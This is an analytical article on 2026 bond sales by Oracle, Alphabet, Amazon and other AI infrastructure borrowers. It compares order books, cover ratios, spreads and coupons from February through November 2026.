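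Oracle also got its record order book only after promising to limit its borrowing, which suggests that lenders were not eager to finance AI without reassurance. The day before the sale, it said it would raise about half of its $50 billion from shares and similar securities and did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026. Some investors had expected it to sell $40 billion to $60 billion of debt that year, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). One portfolio manager told IFR that the plan was a "huge positive" because Oracle recognised that it could not rely on the investment-grade market for everything.

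The demand eased concern about AI-related debt only briefly. Mark Clegg, a senior trader at Allspring Global Investments who had seen the big AI financings as a source of fear in the market, said the sale could be the "all-clear" for taking risk in investment-grade bonds. But by that Friday, technology was one of the two weakest sectors in the US corporate bond market. Raque (2026), in *US Credit Weekly*, attributed this to renewed fears about AI and the size of Oracle's sale.

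The comparison with Oracle supports the view that buyers cared most about the borrower's ability to repay. They also appear to have considered Alphabet's spending plan, which had probably raised its spreads a little by making further bond sales likely. The asset manager Schroders found much the same across the sector. According to The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026), hyperscalers' spreads in early 2026 were more than 25 basis points above the investment-grade average and at their highest in ten years relative to the market.

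The companies in that average had very different spreads. Alphabet's new bonds had an average spread of 62 basis points, below the market's 75, while Oracle's fixed-rate bonds averaged 148. Even before its sale, Oracle had about $95 billion of debt in the main US investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance, so it probably raised the sector's average a lot.

Shareholders were less comfortable than bondholders. The share prices of all five hyperscalers had fallen since the start of the year, Axios noted. Investors withdrew $1.42 billion from US share funds in the week to 11 February as they reduced their holdings of the largest companies, partly over AI spending, according to Reuters' *Europe, Asia lead equity fund inflows as US records weekly outflow* (2026). The contrast makes more sense if bond buyers cared only whether Alphabet could repay them. If their orders had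 reflected enthusiasm for AI, one would expect shareholders to have shared it, since they stand to gain most from its success.

The 100-year sterling bond is the best evidence for Akoner's reading, since it drew orders for almost ten times the £1 billion on offer. Yet British pension funds and insurers need long-dated bonds and might have bought one from any very strong borrower. Alex Ralph, who helps manage a Nedgroup Investments bond fund, could not justify lending to most companies for so long, especially in a changing industry, and said such bonds tend to appear near the top of a market.

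### Why the order books looked alike

Orders for both sales peaked at five to six times the amount of bonds on offer. By these ratios alone, investors seemed to like the two companies about equally.

The ratios are similar because the banks had already allowed for the difference between the companies by opening Oracle's 40-year bond at T+225 and Alphabet's at about T+120. A cover ratio mostly reflects how well the banks judged the opening spread. If Oracle had offered its three-year bond at T+27, as Alphabet did, it would probably have received very few orders, because investors could already buy a slightly shorter Oracle bond at T+99.

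Some investors bought Oracle's bonds because they thought they were cheap, not necessarily because they thought the company was safe. The Star reported that two Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expected the spread on the 40-year bond to fall by as much as 50 basis points, from the opening 225 over Treasuries to about 175. The banks cut the spread by 30 basis points on the day of the sale, which left buyers about 20 of the forecast 50 to gain from.

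Both books also contained inflated orders, and nobody outside the banks can say which contained more. The spreads are more reliable evidence of demand because investors bought bonds at those spreads.

### Cash looking for bonds

US investment-grade bond funds took in $43.3 billion in January, the most in any month for five years, and the week of Alphabet's sale was the eleventh in a row with inflows, according to *Investors pour another US$4 bil into US high-grade bond funds* (Barbuscia, 2026). But companies were also selling bonds at a record pace, so investors had no shortage of bonds to choose from.

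The next table compares the two, in billions of dollars. The bond sales and cover ratios for January and the first week of February come from Informa Connect. The weekly fund flows and the sales for Alphabet's week come from BondbloX, a bond-trading platform, whose count of sales may differ somewhat from Informa Connect's. Each fund-flow week ends on a Wednesday.

| | January | Week of Oracle's sale | Week of Alphabet's sale |
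|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds sold | 219.5 | 61.1 | 40.3 |
| Flows into investment-grade funds | 43.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Flows as a share of sales | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Average cover ratio (probably final) | 4.31 | 3.54 | – |

Raque reported in *US Credit Weekly* that January was the busiest January on record for bond sales and the fifth-busiest month overall, and that banks expected another $185 billion to $200 billion in February. The week of Oracle's sale was the busiest February week ever, with total sales about $10 billion above the highest forecast. Alphabet's $20 billion made up half of the following week's total.

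New money in the funds could have paid for only a tenth to a fifth of these bonds. Insurers, pension funds and foreign investors bought many of the others, and much of their cash came from older bonds. JPMorgan forecast $1.81 trillion of US investment-grade bond sales in 2026 and estimated that companies would have to refinance more than $1 trillion of debt that year. When a company repays a bond, its holders have to reinvest the money. Investors therefore had to absorb far less extra debt than the total of new bonds.

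Yields gave investors another reason to buy. Investment-grade corporate bonds yielded 4.8% on average on 11 February, against an average of 4.15% over the previous two decades. Only 0.75 percentage points of that 4.8% was the spread over Treasuries, which was close to its narrowest in decades. An insurer that needs to earn 4.5% to meet its promises may be satisfied with 4.8% and care little how much of it comes from the spread. Spreads can then stay low even if investors are not especially confident about the companies. Informa Connect made a similar point about investors whose mandates require them to buy investment-grade bonds and who wanted to buy before yields fell.

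The order books of companies outside AI are the most direct test, and they suggest that cash explains much of the demand. Investors placed orders for an average of 4.1 times the bonds on sale in the first weeks of 2026, up from 3.8 times in 2025, according to Barbuscia, who did not specify whether these were peak or final orders. Oracle's and Alphabet's cover ratios were not far from this average on either measure. GE Vernova's final orders were 8.2 times the bonds it sold, with $9.55 billion of orders for $1 billion of 30-year bonds. GE Vernova does have some exposure to AI, because data centres are raising demand for its turbines and grid equipment. But the drug company Amgen and the aircraft-parts maker Howmet, which sold bonds a week after Alphabet, also finished with higher cover ratios than Oracle.

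Borrowers in general also had to offer very little extra yield to sell their bonds in early 2026, when the new-issue concession averaged two basis points, down from 3.3 in 2025.

Investors had plenty of cash but were still selective. High-yield bond funds lost $84 million in the week that investment-grade funds gained $4.3 billion. The average cover ratio fell from January to early February as more bonds arrived, and investors withdrew an average of 28.8% of their orders once spreads came down, compared with 20% in January. Abundant cash can explain the size of Alphabet's order book but not the 100-basis-point gap between Alphabet's 40-year bond and Oracle's, since the same investors could have bought either with the same cash.

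### Forecasts of much more debt

In February, bond investors worried most that the hyperscalers would keep borrowing on this scale. Several banks had published forecasts, which newspapers often compared even though they measured different things. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Forecaster | What it counted | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BofA Securities | US corporate bonds of the five largest hyperscalers | 121 | more than 300 |
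| Morgan Stanley | Debt of hyperscalers and related AI infrastructure | 165 | 400 |
| JPMorgan | Deals related to AI and data centres | – | about 300 a year for five years |
| UBS | All technology debt | – | more than 900 |

Accounts differ on what Morgan Stanley's $400 billion forecast covered. The Standard (2026) and Martin and Vossos described all of it as borrowing by hyperscalers. Advisor Perspectives described it as all debt tied to AI, and Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* (2026) as debt for hyperscalers "and related infrastructure". The broader description is probably right, because it would help to explain why Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 was so much higher than BofA's. If so, the two banks may not have disagreed much about the hyperscalers' own borrowing. By June, Morgan Stanley was forecasting nearly $570 billion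 of AI-related debt worldwide, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

By 9 February, 11% of the way through the year, Oracle and Alphabet had already sold $45 billion of dollar bonds, or 15% of BofA's minimum forecast. Andrea Seminara, chief executive of the hedge fund Redhedge, told Martin and Vossos that the hyperscalers would "keep coming and big" and were testing demand wherever they could find it.

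Analysts had been warning about the effect on spreads since the autumn. In November, a JPMorgan strategist spoke of "supply indigestion", and Morgan Stanley described how it might spread to other borrowers, according to another Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Technology companies consider their AI projects so important that they are less sensitive than most borrowers to interest rates. They can afford to offer investors a generous concession, which other companies may then have to match. AI borrowing could therefore make debt more expensive for companies outside AI, such as a food company.

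There was little sign of this by mid-February. Concessions were smaller than in 2025, and the average investment-grade spread had narrowed by three basis points since the start of the year. Zachary Griffiths of CreditSights still expected the hyperscalers to weigh on the market, but told Barbuscia that investors seemed comfortable for now because of the yields. Christian Hoffmann, head of fixed income at Thornburg Investment Management, noted that the hyperscalers' spreads had widened within the indices. Buyers seem to have demanded wider spreads only from the companies causing the extra supply.

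Mikkelsen had forecast that the average spread would rise to between 100 and 110 basis points in 2026, 25 to 35 above its level on 11 February. If the spread on Alphabet's 40-year bond rose by 30 basis points and Treasury yields did not change, the bond's price would fall by about $45 per $1,000 of face value, or more than nine months of interest.

### Too much of one borrower

Limits on how much of one company's debt a fund may hold could restrict demand before doubts about credit do. A $10 billion fund that may keep at most 2% of its money in any one company's debt can own $200 million of Oracle's bonds. If it already has $190 million, it can buy only $10 million more, however high the spread. The portfolio manager quoted by IFR thought Oracle's bonds might trade worse than its finances justified because "everyone owns it". Alphabet had far less debt outstanding than Oracle, so most funds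 probably had more room for its bonds in February, though each new sale would use up some of that room.

Bond indices have the opposite effect. A fund that tracks the US investment-grade market has to buy new bonds roughly in proportion to their size. The market is worth about $8 trillion, so Alphabet's $20 billion came to about 0.25% of it, and a $10 billion index fund would have needed about $25 million of the bonds. Managers who choose their own bonds but are judged against the index also take a risk if they buy none. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* reported MUFG's estimate that AI-related sectors made up 18% of the index at the end of 2025, more than any other group except banks. Some of the orders for Alphabet's bonds must therefore have come from funds with no particular opinion about AI.

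Alphabet and Oracle both behaved as though demand had limits. Oracle capped its sale, and Alphabet raised more than a third of its money in sterling and Swiss francs. Martin and Vossos saw Alphabet's foreign-currency sales as a way to borrow heavily without overwhelming any one market. A source told 9fin that Alphabet probably also wanted a wider range of investors and less exposure to exchange rates, so the choice does not prove it was short of dollar buyers.

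### The sell-off in software

AI was also hurting other borrowers. Software shares had fallen sharply after a release by the AI company Anthropic led investors to fear that its Claude models would replace some existing software. Lenders to software companies had reason to worry too, because their repayment depends on the same future revenue. Karthik Nandyal, co-founder of CredCore, told The Standard that AI had reduced these companies' cash flows and that investors had to redo much of their pricing from January 2025. CredCore sells AI tools to credit investors, so he has an interest in making this claim, but the weakness of technology bonds that week is consistent with it.

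Betting on AI is complicated for a fund that owns many companies' debt. If AI succeeds, Alphabet's bonds pay only their coupons, while some of the fund's loans to software companies may go bad. If it fails, the software companies may recover, but the hyperscalers will be left with debts for data centres that few customers need. Ashok Bhatia, chief investment officer for fixed income at the asset manager Neuberger Berman, told Axios that AI could also succeed while the companies that paid for it do badly. He compared them with the American companies that borrowed to drill for shale oil. They produced plenty of it, but in his view "everybody else" got the benefit.

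## Did the demand hold up at later sales in 2026?

Investors kept lending to Alphabet on a large scale, but they charged more. When the company returned to the dollar market on 6 August 2026, orders peaked at about $115 billion, more than in February. The spread on its 40-year bond was 130 basis points, compared with 95 in February. Other AI borrowers fared worse that summer, and in July it was briefly unclear how much more of their debt investors would buy.

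### Late February

Oracle's bonds lost value within weeks of their sale, while Alphabet's held up. The table gives the spreads on both companies' February bonds in basis points, using Bysouth's figures for 27 February.

| Approximate years to maturity | Alphabet at sale | Alphabet, 27 February | Oracle at sale | Oracle, 27 February | Gap, 27 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 25.4 | 95 | 99.7 | 74 |
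| 5 | 43 | 41.3 | 115 | 131.3 | 90 |
| 7 | 53 | 51.1 | 130 | 150.0 | 99 |
| 10 | 63 | 60.8 | 145 | 165.8 | 105 |
| 20 | 75 | 75.7 | 170 | 208.8 | 133 |
| 30 | 83 | 83.9 | 180 | 217.6 | 134 |
| 40 | 95 | 97.8 | 195 | 239.9 | 142 |
| Average, weighted by size | 61.7 | 61.0 | 147.8 | 173.7 | 113 |

Alphabet's average spread had risen by about two basis points since 13 February but was still slightly below its level at the sale. Oracle's had risen by 26 basis points. Treasury yields fell during the month, so a buyer who paid $993 for $1,000 of Alphabet's 40-year bond could have sold it for about $1,019. A buyer who paid $998 for Oracle's 40-year bond could have sold it for only $973. The Oracle bond was one of the five worst performers among the new issues Bysouth tracked, and three of the other four were high-yield bonds.

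In hindsight, Alphabet's February price also looked better for buyers. The spread on its ten-year bond had gone from five basis points above Disney's to seven below. Its 30-year spread was now lower than GE Vernova's, and its 20-year spread was lower than Thermo Fisher's. This fits the idea that Alphabet had paid extra in February partly because it was selling so much debt at once.

Later in February, the medical company Abbott Laboratories also sold $20 billion of dollar bonds. Abbott is rated one step below Alphabet at Moody's and two below at S&P, which was considering downgrading Abbott. Investors ordered about 2.4 times as many bonds as Abbott sold, a figure that probably reflects final orders. Alphabet's final ratio was most likely between about four and five.

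Abbott paid almost the same spreads as Alphabet despite its much smaller order book. Its spreads were two or three basis points higher on bonds of up to ten years, and three to five lower on 30- and 40-year bonds. So Alphabet's extra orders lowered its spreads very little, and not at all on the longest bonds, where investors had the most reason to worry about AI and further borrowing.

### Amazon's record sale in March

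Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds on 10 March, after suggesting it would sell $25 billion to $30 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The timing was poor, as war in the Middle East had pushed oil prices up by 30% the day before and no company had sold bonds in the United States that day. On 11 March Amazon sold a further €14.5 billion of bonds. IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026) put the total at $53.8 billion and the combined orders at $158 billion. The money was for data centres and chips, and for an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

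Amazon's dollar sale drew a record $119 billion of orders, but that was only 3.2 times the bonds sold. Oracle's ratio had been 4.3, and the average for US investment-grade sales in 2026 was about 4.1, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The lower ratio is little evidence of weak demand, because Amazon would have needed about $160 billion of dollar orders to match Oracle's, far more than any company had ever drawn. Investors had still offered over $100 billion for a third AI borrower in six weeks, during a war.

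### July

Investors had much more debt to absorb by summer. Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon each sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in June and early July. Amazon's sale on 7 July went less well than its sale in March. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* reported that orders peaked at $62 billion and fell to $41 billion once the banks lowered the spread. Amazon lost about a third of its orders, compared with about 6% in March.

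*The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon also had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds. One investor told GlobalCapital that buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds, since these companies would soon be selling more. Amazon seems to have understood that buyers expected this. TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the sale, the company had now met its dollar funding needs for 2026.

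The next table puts the large technology sales side by side, in billions of dollars.

| Sale | Amount | Peak book | Final book | Peak cover ratio | Final cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, February | 25 | 129 | 109 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Alphabet, February | 20 | 100–115 | – | 5.0–5.75 | – |
| Amazon, March | 37 | about 126 | 119 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Amazon, July | 25 | 62 | 41 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet, August | 25 | about 115 | – | 4.6 | – |

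Amazon's final ratio halved, from 3.2 in March to 1.6 in July, but news reports often mixed peak and final ratios. Ma compared the final ratio in March with the peak ratio in July (2.5), which understates the fall. Murugaboopathy (2026), in an analysis for Reuters, compared the peak ratio in March (3.4) with the final ratio in July, which slightly overstates it.

### Where the "five times to two times" figure comes from

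The most widely quoted sign of trouble was a fall in the hyperscalers' cover ratio from nearly five in February to below two in July. Ma and Murugaboopathy both repeated this claim, but its only source is a short note dated 15 July by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo. Apollo (2026) calculated the ratio for each tranche from Bloomberg data but did not specify whether the orders were peak or final.

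The July figure probably rests on Amazon's sale alone. If so, it uses final orders, because Amazon's peak ratio was above two. The February figure is harder to reproduce. Bysouth also used Bloomberg data and had cover ratios for Oracle's eight bonds in dollars and Alphabet's five in sterling, but none for Alphabet's dollar bonds. The simple average of those 13 ratios is 4.7, which would fit "nearly five", but the 100-year sterling bond, at 9.8, raises it considerably. Oracle's bonds alone average 4.1.

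This reconstruction is a guess, and Slok may have used a different set of bonds. But the "nearly five" figure may not include Alphabet's $20 billion sale, and it may partly reflect British pension funds' demand for very long bonds. The final ratio on large dollar sales is a fairer measure, and it fell from 4.3 for Oracle to 1.6 for Amazon. That is still a steep drop, and it was specific to these companies. Ma reported that the ratio for investment-grade bonds in general fell by only about half a point over the same months.

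### How far prices fell

Murugaboopathy found that 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 had higher yields on 28 July than when they were issued, with a median rise of about 22 basis points. Treasury yields had also risen, which makes this weaker evidence that demand had fallen.

Spreads are a better guide, and they had widened too. In early July, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds rose by 12 basis points in a week and Meta's by 16, while the investment-grade average rose by two, according to TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026). The asset manager Sage Advisory estimated that Amazon's July sale widened the spread on one of Amazon's 30-year bonds by about 20 basis points. Murugaboopathy also reported that the median new-issue concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, though the latest reading came from a single Amazon sale.

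Demand was weakest in the last week of July, when a firm linked to the asset manager BlackRock sold $12.5 billion of bonds tied to a Meta data centre in Texas, Advisor Perspectives reported. Early orders were so thin that the banks kept the spread at the initial price talk, which is rare for investment-grade debt. But the bonds were tied to one project and Meta did not issue them itself, so they are weaker evidence of investors' willingness to lend to Meta as a whole.

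Large order books did not protect buyers from losses. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, drew $90 billion of orders for its bonds in June, but by 21 July its 30-year bond had lost about 10% of its value, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Amazon's July sale drew far fewer orders, yet its 30- and 40-year bonds had fallen by only two percentage points and their spreads had barely widened. The comparison is rough because SpaceX's bonds had been trading for two weeks longer and its credit is weaker.

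### Why investors became choosier

Supply was the most common explanation. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $194 billion of bonds between January and 7 July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, Murugaboopathy reported. Nvidia and SpaceX brought the total to $244 billion, according to TrendForce. Goldman Sachs expected the five hyperscalers to sell about $250 billion in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027. Goldman's 2026 figure is lower than BofA's February forecast of more than $300 billion, but investors pricing a 40-year bond also had to consider 2027. JPMorgan strategists told clients in July that the hyperscalers' spreads had widened because investors were trying to price the faster pace of sales.

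Investors also had new doubts about AI's profits. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that was much cheaper to use than the leading American ones, and technology shares fell sharply. If customers switched to cheaper models, the companies building data centres might earn less from those centres.

The effect was clearest at Oracle. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises when investors worry more about default. The price for five years of protection on Oracle's debt rose to a record 212 basis points, or $212,000 a year to insure $10 million of bonds, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). S&P cut Oracle's rating that month to BBB-, one step above high yield.

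GlobalCapital reported that the same protection cost between 57 and 78 basis points for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, so investors were clearly still separating strong borrowers from weak ones. But protection for Alphabet had cost only 34 basis points a year earlier. The price had risen by at least 23 basis points, as some of investors' worry in July extended even to the strongest company in the group.

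Buyers were most reluctant to buy long-term bonds. TrendForce reported that orders for Amazon's five-year bonds in July were about 20% higher than those for its 30-year bonds. In February, by contrast, Oracle's 30-year bond drew more final orders than its five-year bond.

### What had changed at Alphabet

Alphabet had added to the worry by raising its planned capital expenditure for 2026. In February it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. By July the guidance was $180 billion to $190 billion, and the company then raised it again, to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

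Alphabet also reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2004. Capital expenditure exceeded operating cash flow by $5.9 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Alphabet had generated $73.3 billion of free cash flow in 2025, but a careful reader of the February accounts could have predicted the shortfall.

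But Alphabet had also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June, partly to Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway. That is more than four times what it raised in the February bond sale, and it is better for lenders than more borrowing because Alphabet never has to repay the money. The company still had more cash than debt, by about $49 billion according to The Next Web and $20 billion according to CreditSights figures quoted by GlobalCapital. The CreditSights figure is probably lower because it counts more kinds of debt.

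Alphabet was not obviously less able to repay its debt in August than in February. It was spending more than it earned, but it had a lot of new money from shareholders. If investors now wanted a higher spread, the most likely reasons were the amount of debt still to come and less certainty about AI's long-term earnings.

### The August sale

Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in ten parts on 6 August. A rise in Treasury prices had helped improve conditions since July, but portfolio managers still saw the sale as a test. "These deals need higher concessions due to investor appetite softening," Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Advisor Perspectives.

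The August result was close to February's by the measures that usually make headlines. The peak order book was somewhat larger, and the peak cover ratio was 4.6, a little lower than in February but almost twice Amazon's in July. The banks lowered the spread on the 40-year bond by 25 basis points in both sales, from about T+120 to T+95 in February and from T+155 to T+130 in August.

At any given spread, investors evidently wanted less of Alphabet's debt in August than they had in February. Orders were as large as before because the banks started by offering a wider spread. In February, investors ordered over $100 billion of bonds when the longest was offered at about 120 basis points over Treasuries. In August, it took about 155 basis points to attract $115 billion. The final spread on the 40-year bond was 35 basis points wider than in February, which costs Alphabet $8.75 million a year on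 the $2.5 billion it sold at that maturity.

Part of the increase had already happened before the sale. The banks first offered the new bonds at spreads up to 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing debt. The 40-year bond can be compared with the one from February, which matures six months earlier. If the new bond's opening premium was the full 40 basis points, the old bond was trading at about T+115, and the final concession was 15 basis points after the banks cut the spread by 25. If the opening premium was smaller, the old bond's spread was wider and the concession was lower.

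At least 20 of the 35 basis points reflected a fall in the value of Alphabet's existing debt, so at most 15 were a concession to get this sale done. A concession of 15 basis points would be well above February's likely 1 to 5.5, but below what Amazon paid in July. These are estimates from reported price talk, not figures from the banks.

Treasury yields had also risen, so Alphabet's interest rates went up by more than its spreads. The table compares the coupons. The August figures come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), except the figure for the 40-year bond, which comes from The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026).

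| Years | February coupon | August coupon | Rise (percentage points) | Amount sold in August ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 4.500% | – | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.925 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 4.100% | 4.875% | 0.775 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 4.400% | 5.200% | 0.800 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.650 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 5.500% | 6.250% | 0.750 | 3.00 |
| 30 | 5.650% | 6.375% | 0.725 | 4.50 |
| 40 | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.750 | 2.50 |

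The other $1.25 billion was in two short-term floating-rate bonds, whose interest payments change with market rates. The eight fixed-rate bonds have an average coupon of 5.61%, up from 4.80% in February. At the August coupons, Alphabet would pay about $151 million, or 16%, more interest a year on its seven February bonds. On the 40-year bond, a wider spread over Treasuries accounts for a little under half of the rise in the interest rate, and higher Treasury yields account for the rest.

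By then, February's buyers had lost money on paper. At a spread of about 115 basis points over Treasuries, the old 40-year bond would have been worth roughly $910 per $1,000 of face value, down from the $993 they had paid. About two thirds of that loss would have come from higher Treasury yields. The buyers had been right that Alphabet was a safe borrower, but they could have earned considerably more by waiting six months.

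### The promise to come only twice a year

Alphabet also told investors, through its banks, that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. Outlook Business (2026) described this as a response to concerns about a steady flow of new technology bonds.

The expectation of further sales had probably raised Alphabet's spreads in February too. Investors have less reason to wait for the next sale if it is six months away. Oracle had similarly said in February that it did not expect to sell more bonds in 2026.

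The plan limited Alphabet's borrowing less than it may have sounded. Alphabet named no maximum size, and two $25 billion sales a year would be more than it sold in dollars in all of 2025. Alphabet can also change its mind, and the plan covered only the US market. Within two weeks, the company was borrowing in Australia.

### Other currencies, from August to November

Alphabet raised A$5.5 billion ($3.9 billion) on 19 August in its first Australian dollar bond sale. Investors placed orders for more than A$18 billion, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Raises $3.9B in First Australian Bond Sale as AI Spending Surges* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the sale was the largest by a company in that market, more than double Apple's 2015 record. The 20-year bond has a 6.9% coupon.

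October was much harder. Alphabet reported third-quarter free cash flow of negative $9.1 billion, when analysts had expected roughly zero, according to The News International's *Alphabet raises $4.19 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). It had spent $132 billion on capital projects in nine months and kept its guidance for the year, which implied spending another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter.

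On 29 October, Alphabet's shares lost around $500 billion in value, their largest single-day fall ever. Kitson (2026), in *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, blamed the fall on high spending and slow growth in search. Future payments on leases that were not yet on Alphabet's balance sheet had reached $130.5 billion, up from $58.5 billion at the end of 2025.

Two business days after that fall, on 2 November, Alphabet sold €6 billion of euro bonds. Orders exceeded €17 billion, about 2.8 times the amount sold. Lenders had plainly not been scared off as shareholders had, but they wanted much higher yields than in February. Kitson reported that the dollar bond due in 2031 was trading at about 95.43% of face value that day, which works out to a yield of about 5.3%, compared with about 4.2% when Alphabet sold it. No spread was published with the price, so it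 is hard to know how much of the increase was due to Alphabet and how much to Treasury yields.

The company's first Hong Kong and Singapore dollar bonds followed on 12 November. Early orders looked healthy, at more than HK$24 billion and S$2.5 billion. But the banks running the sales had placed HK$12.78 billion of the Hong Kong orders, more than half, and S$790 million of the Singapore ones, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Such figures are rarely published.

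Excluding banks, investors had ordered about HK$11.2 billion of bonds when Alphabet was considering a sale of at least HK$8 billion, and S$1.7 billion when the minimum was S$1.5 billion. Those orders were 1.4 and 1.1 times the minimums, compared with 3.0 and 1.7 times when banks are included. More investors may have ordered later in the day, and Alphabet lowered the yields on the three Hong Kong dollar bonds by 25 to 30 basis points from its first offer, judging by the final yields in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). There is no sign that banks placed a similar share of the orders for Alphabet's US dollar bonds, but no such breakdown is public for those sales.

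On 19 November, Alphabet raised C$6 billion ($4.19 billion) in a four-part bond sale in Canada, where it had also borrowed earlier in the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

These sales brought Alphabet's bond issuance for 2026 to roughly $94 billion, up from $37.3 billion in 2025. The 2026 total assumes that the Hong Kong and Singapore sales raised only their planned minimums. Slightly more than half of it was in currencies other than the US dollar. The other $45 billion came from the February and August dollar sales, so as of late November Alphabet had kept to its plan of two dollar sales a year.
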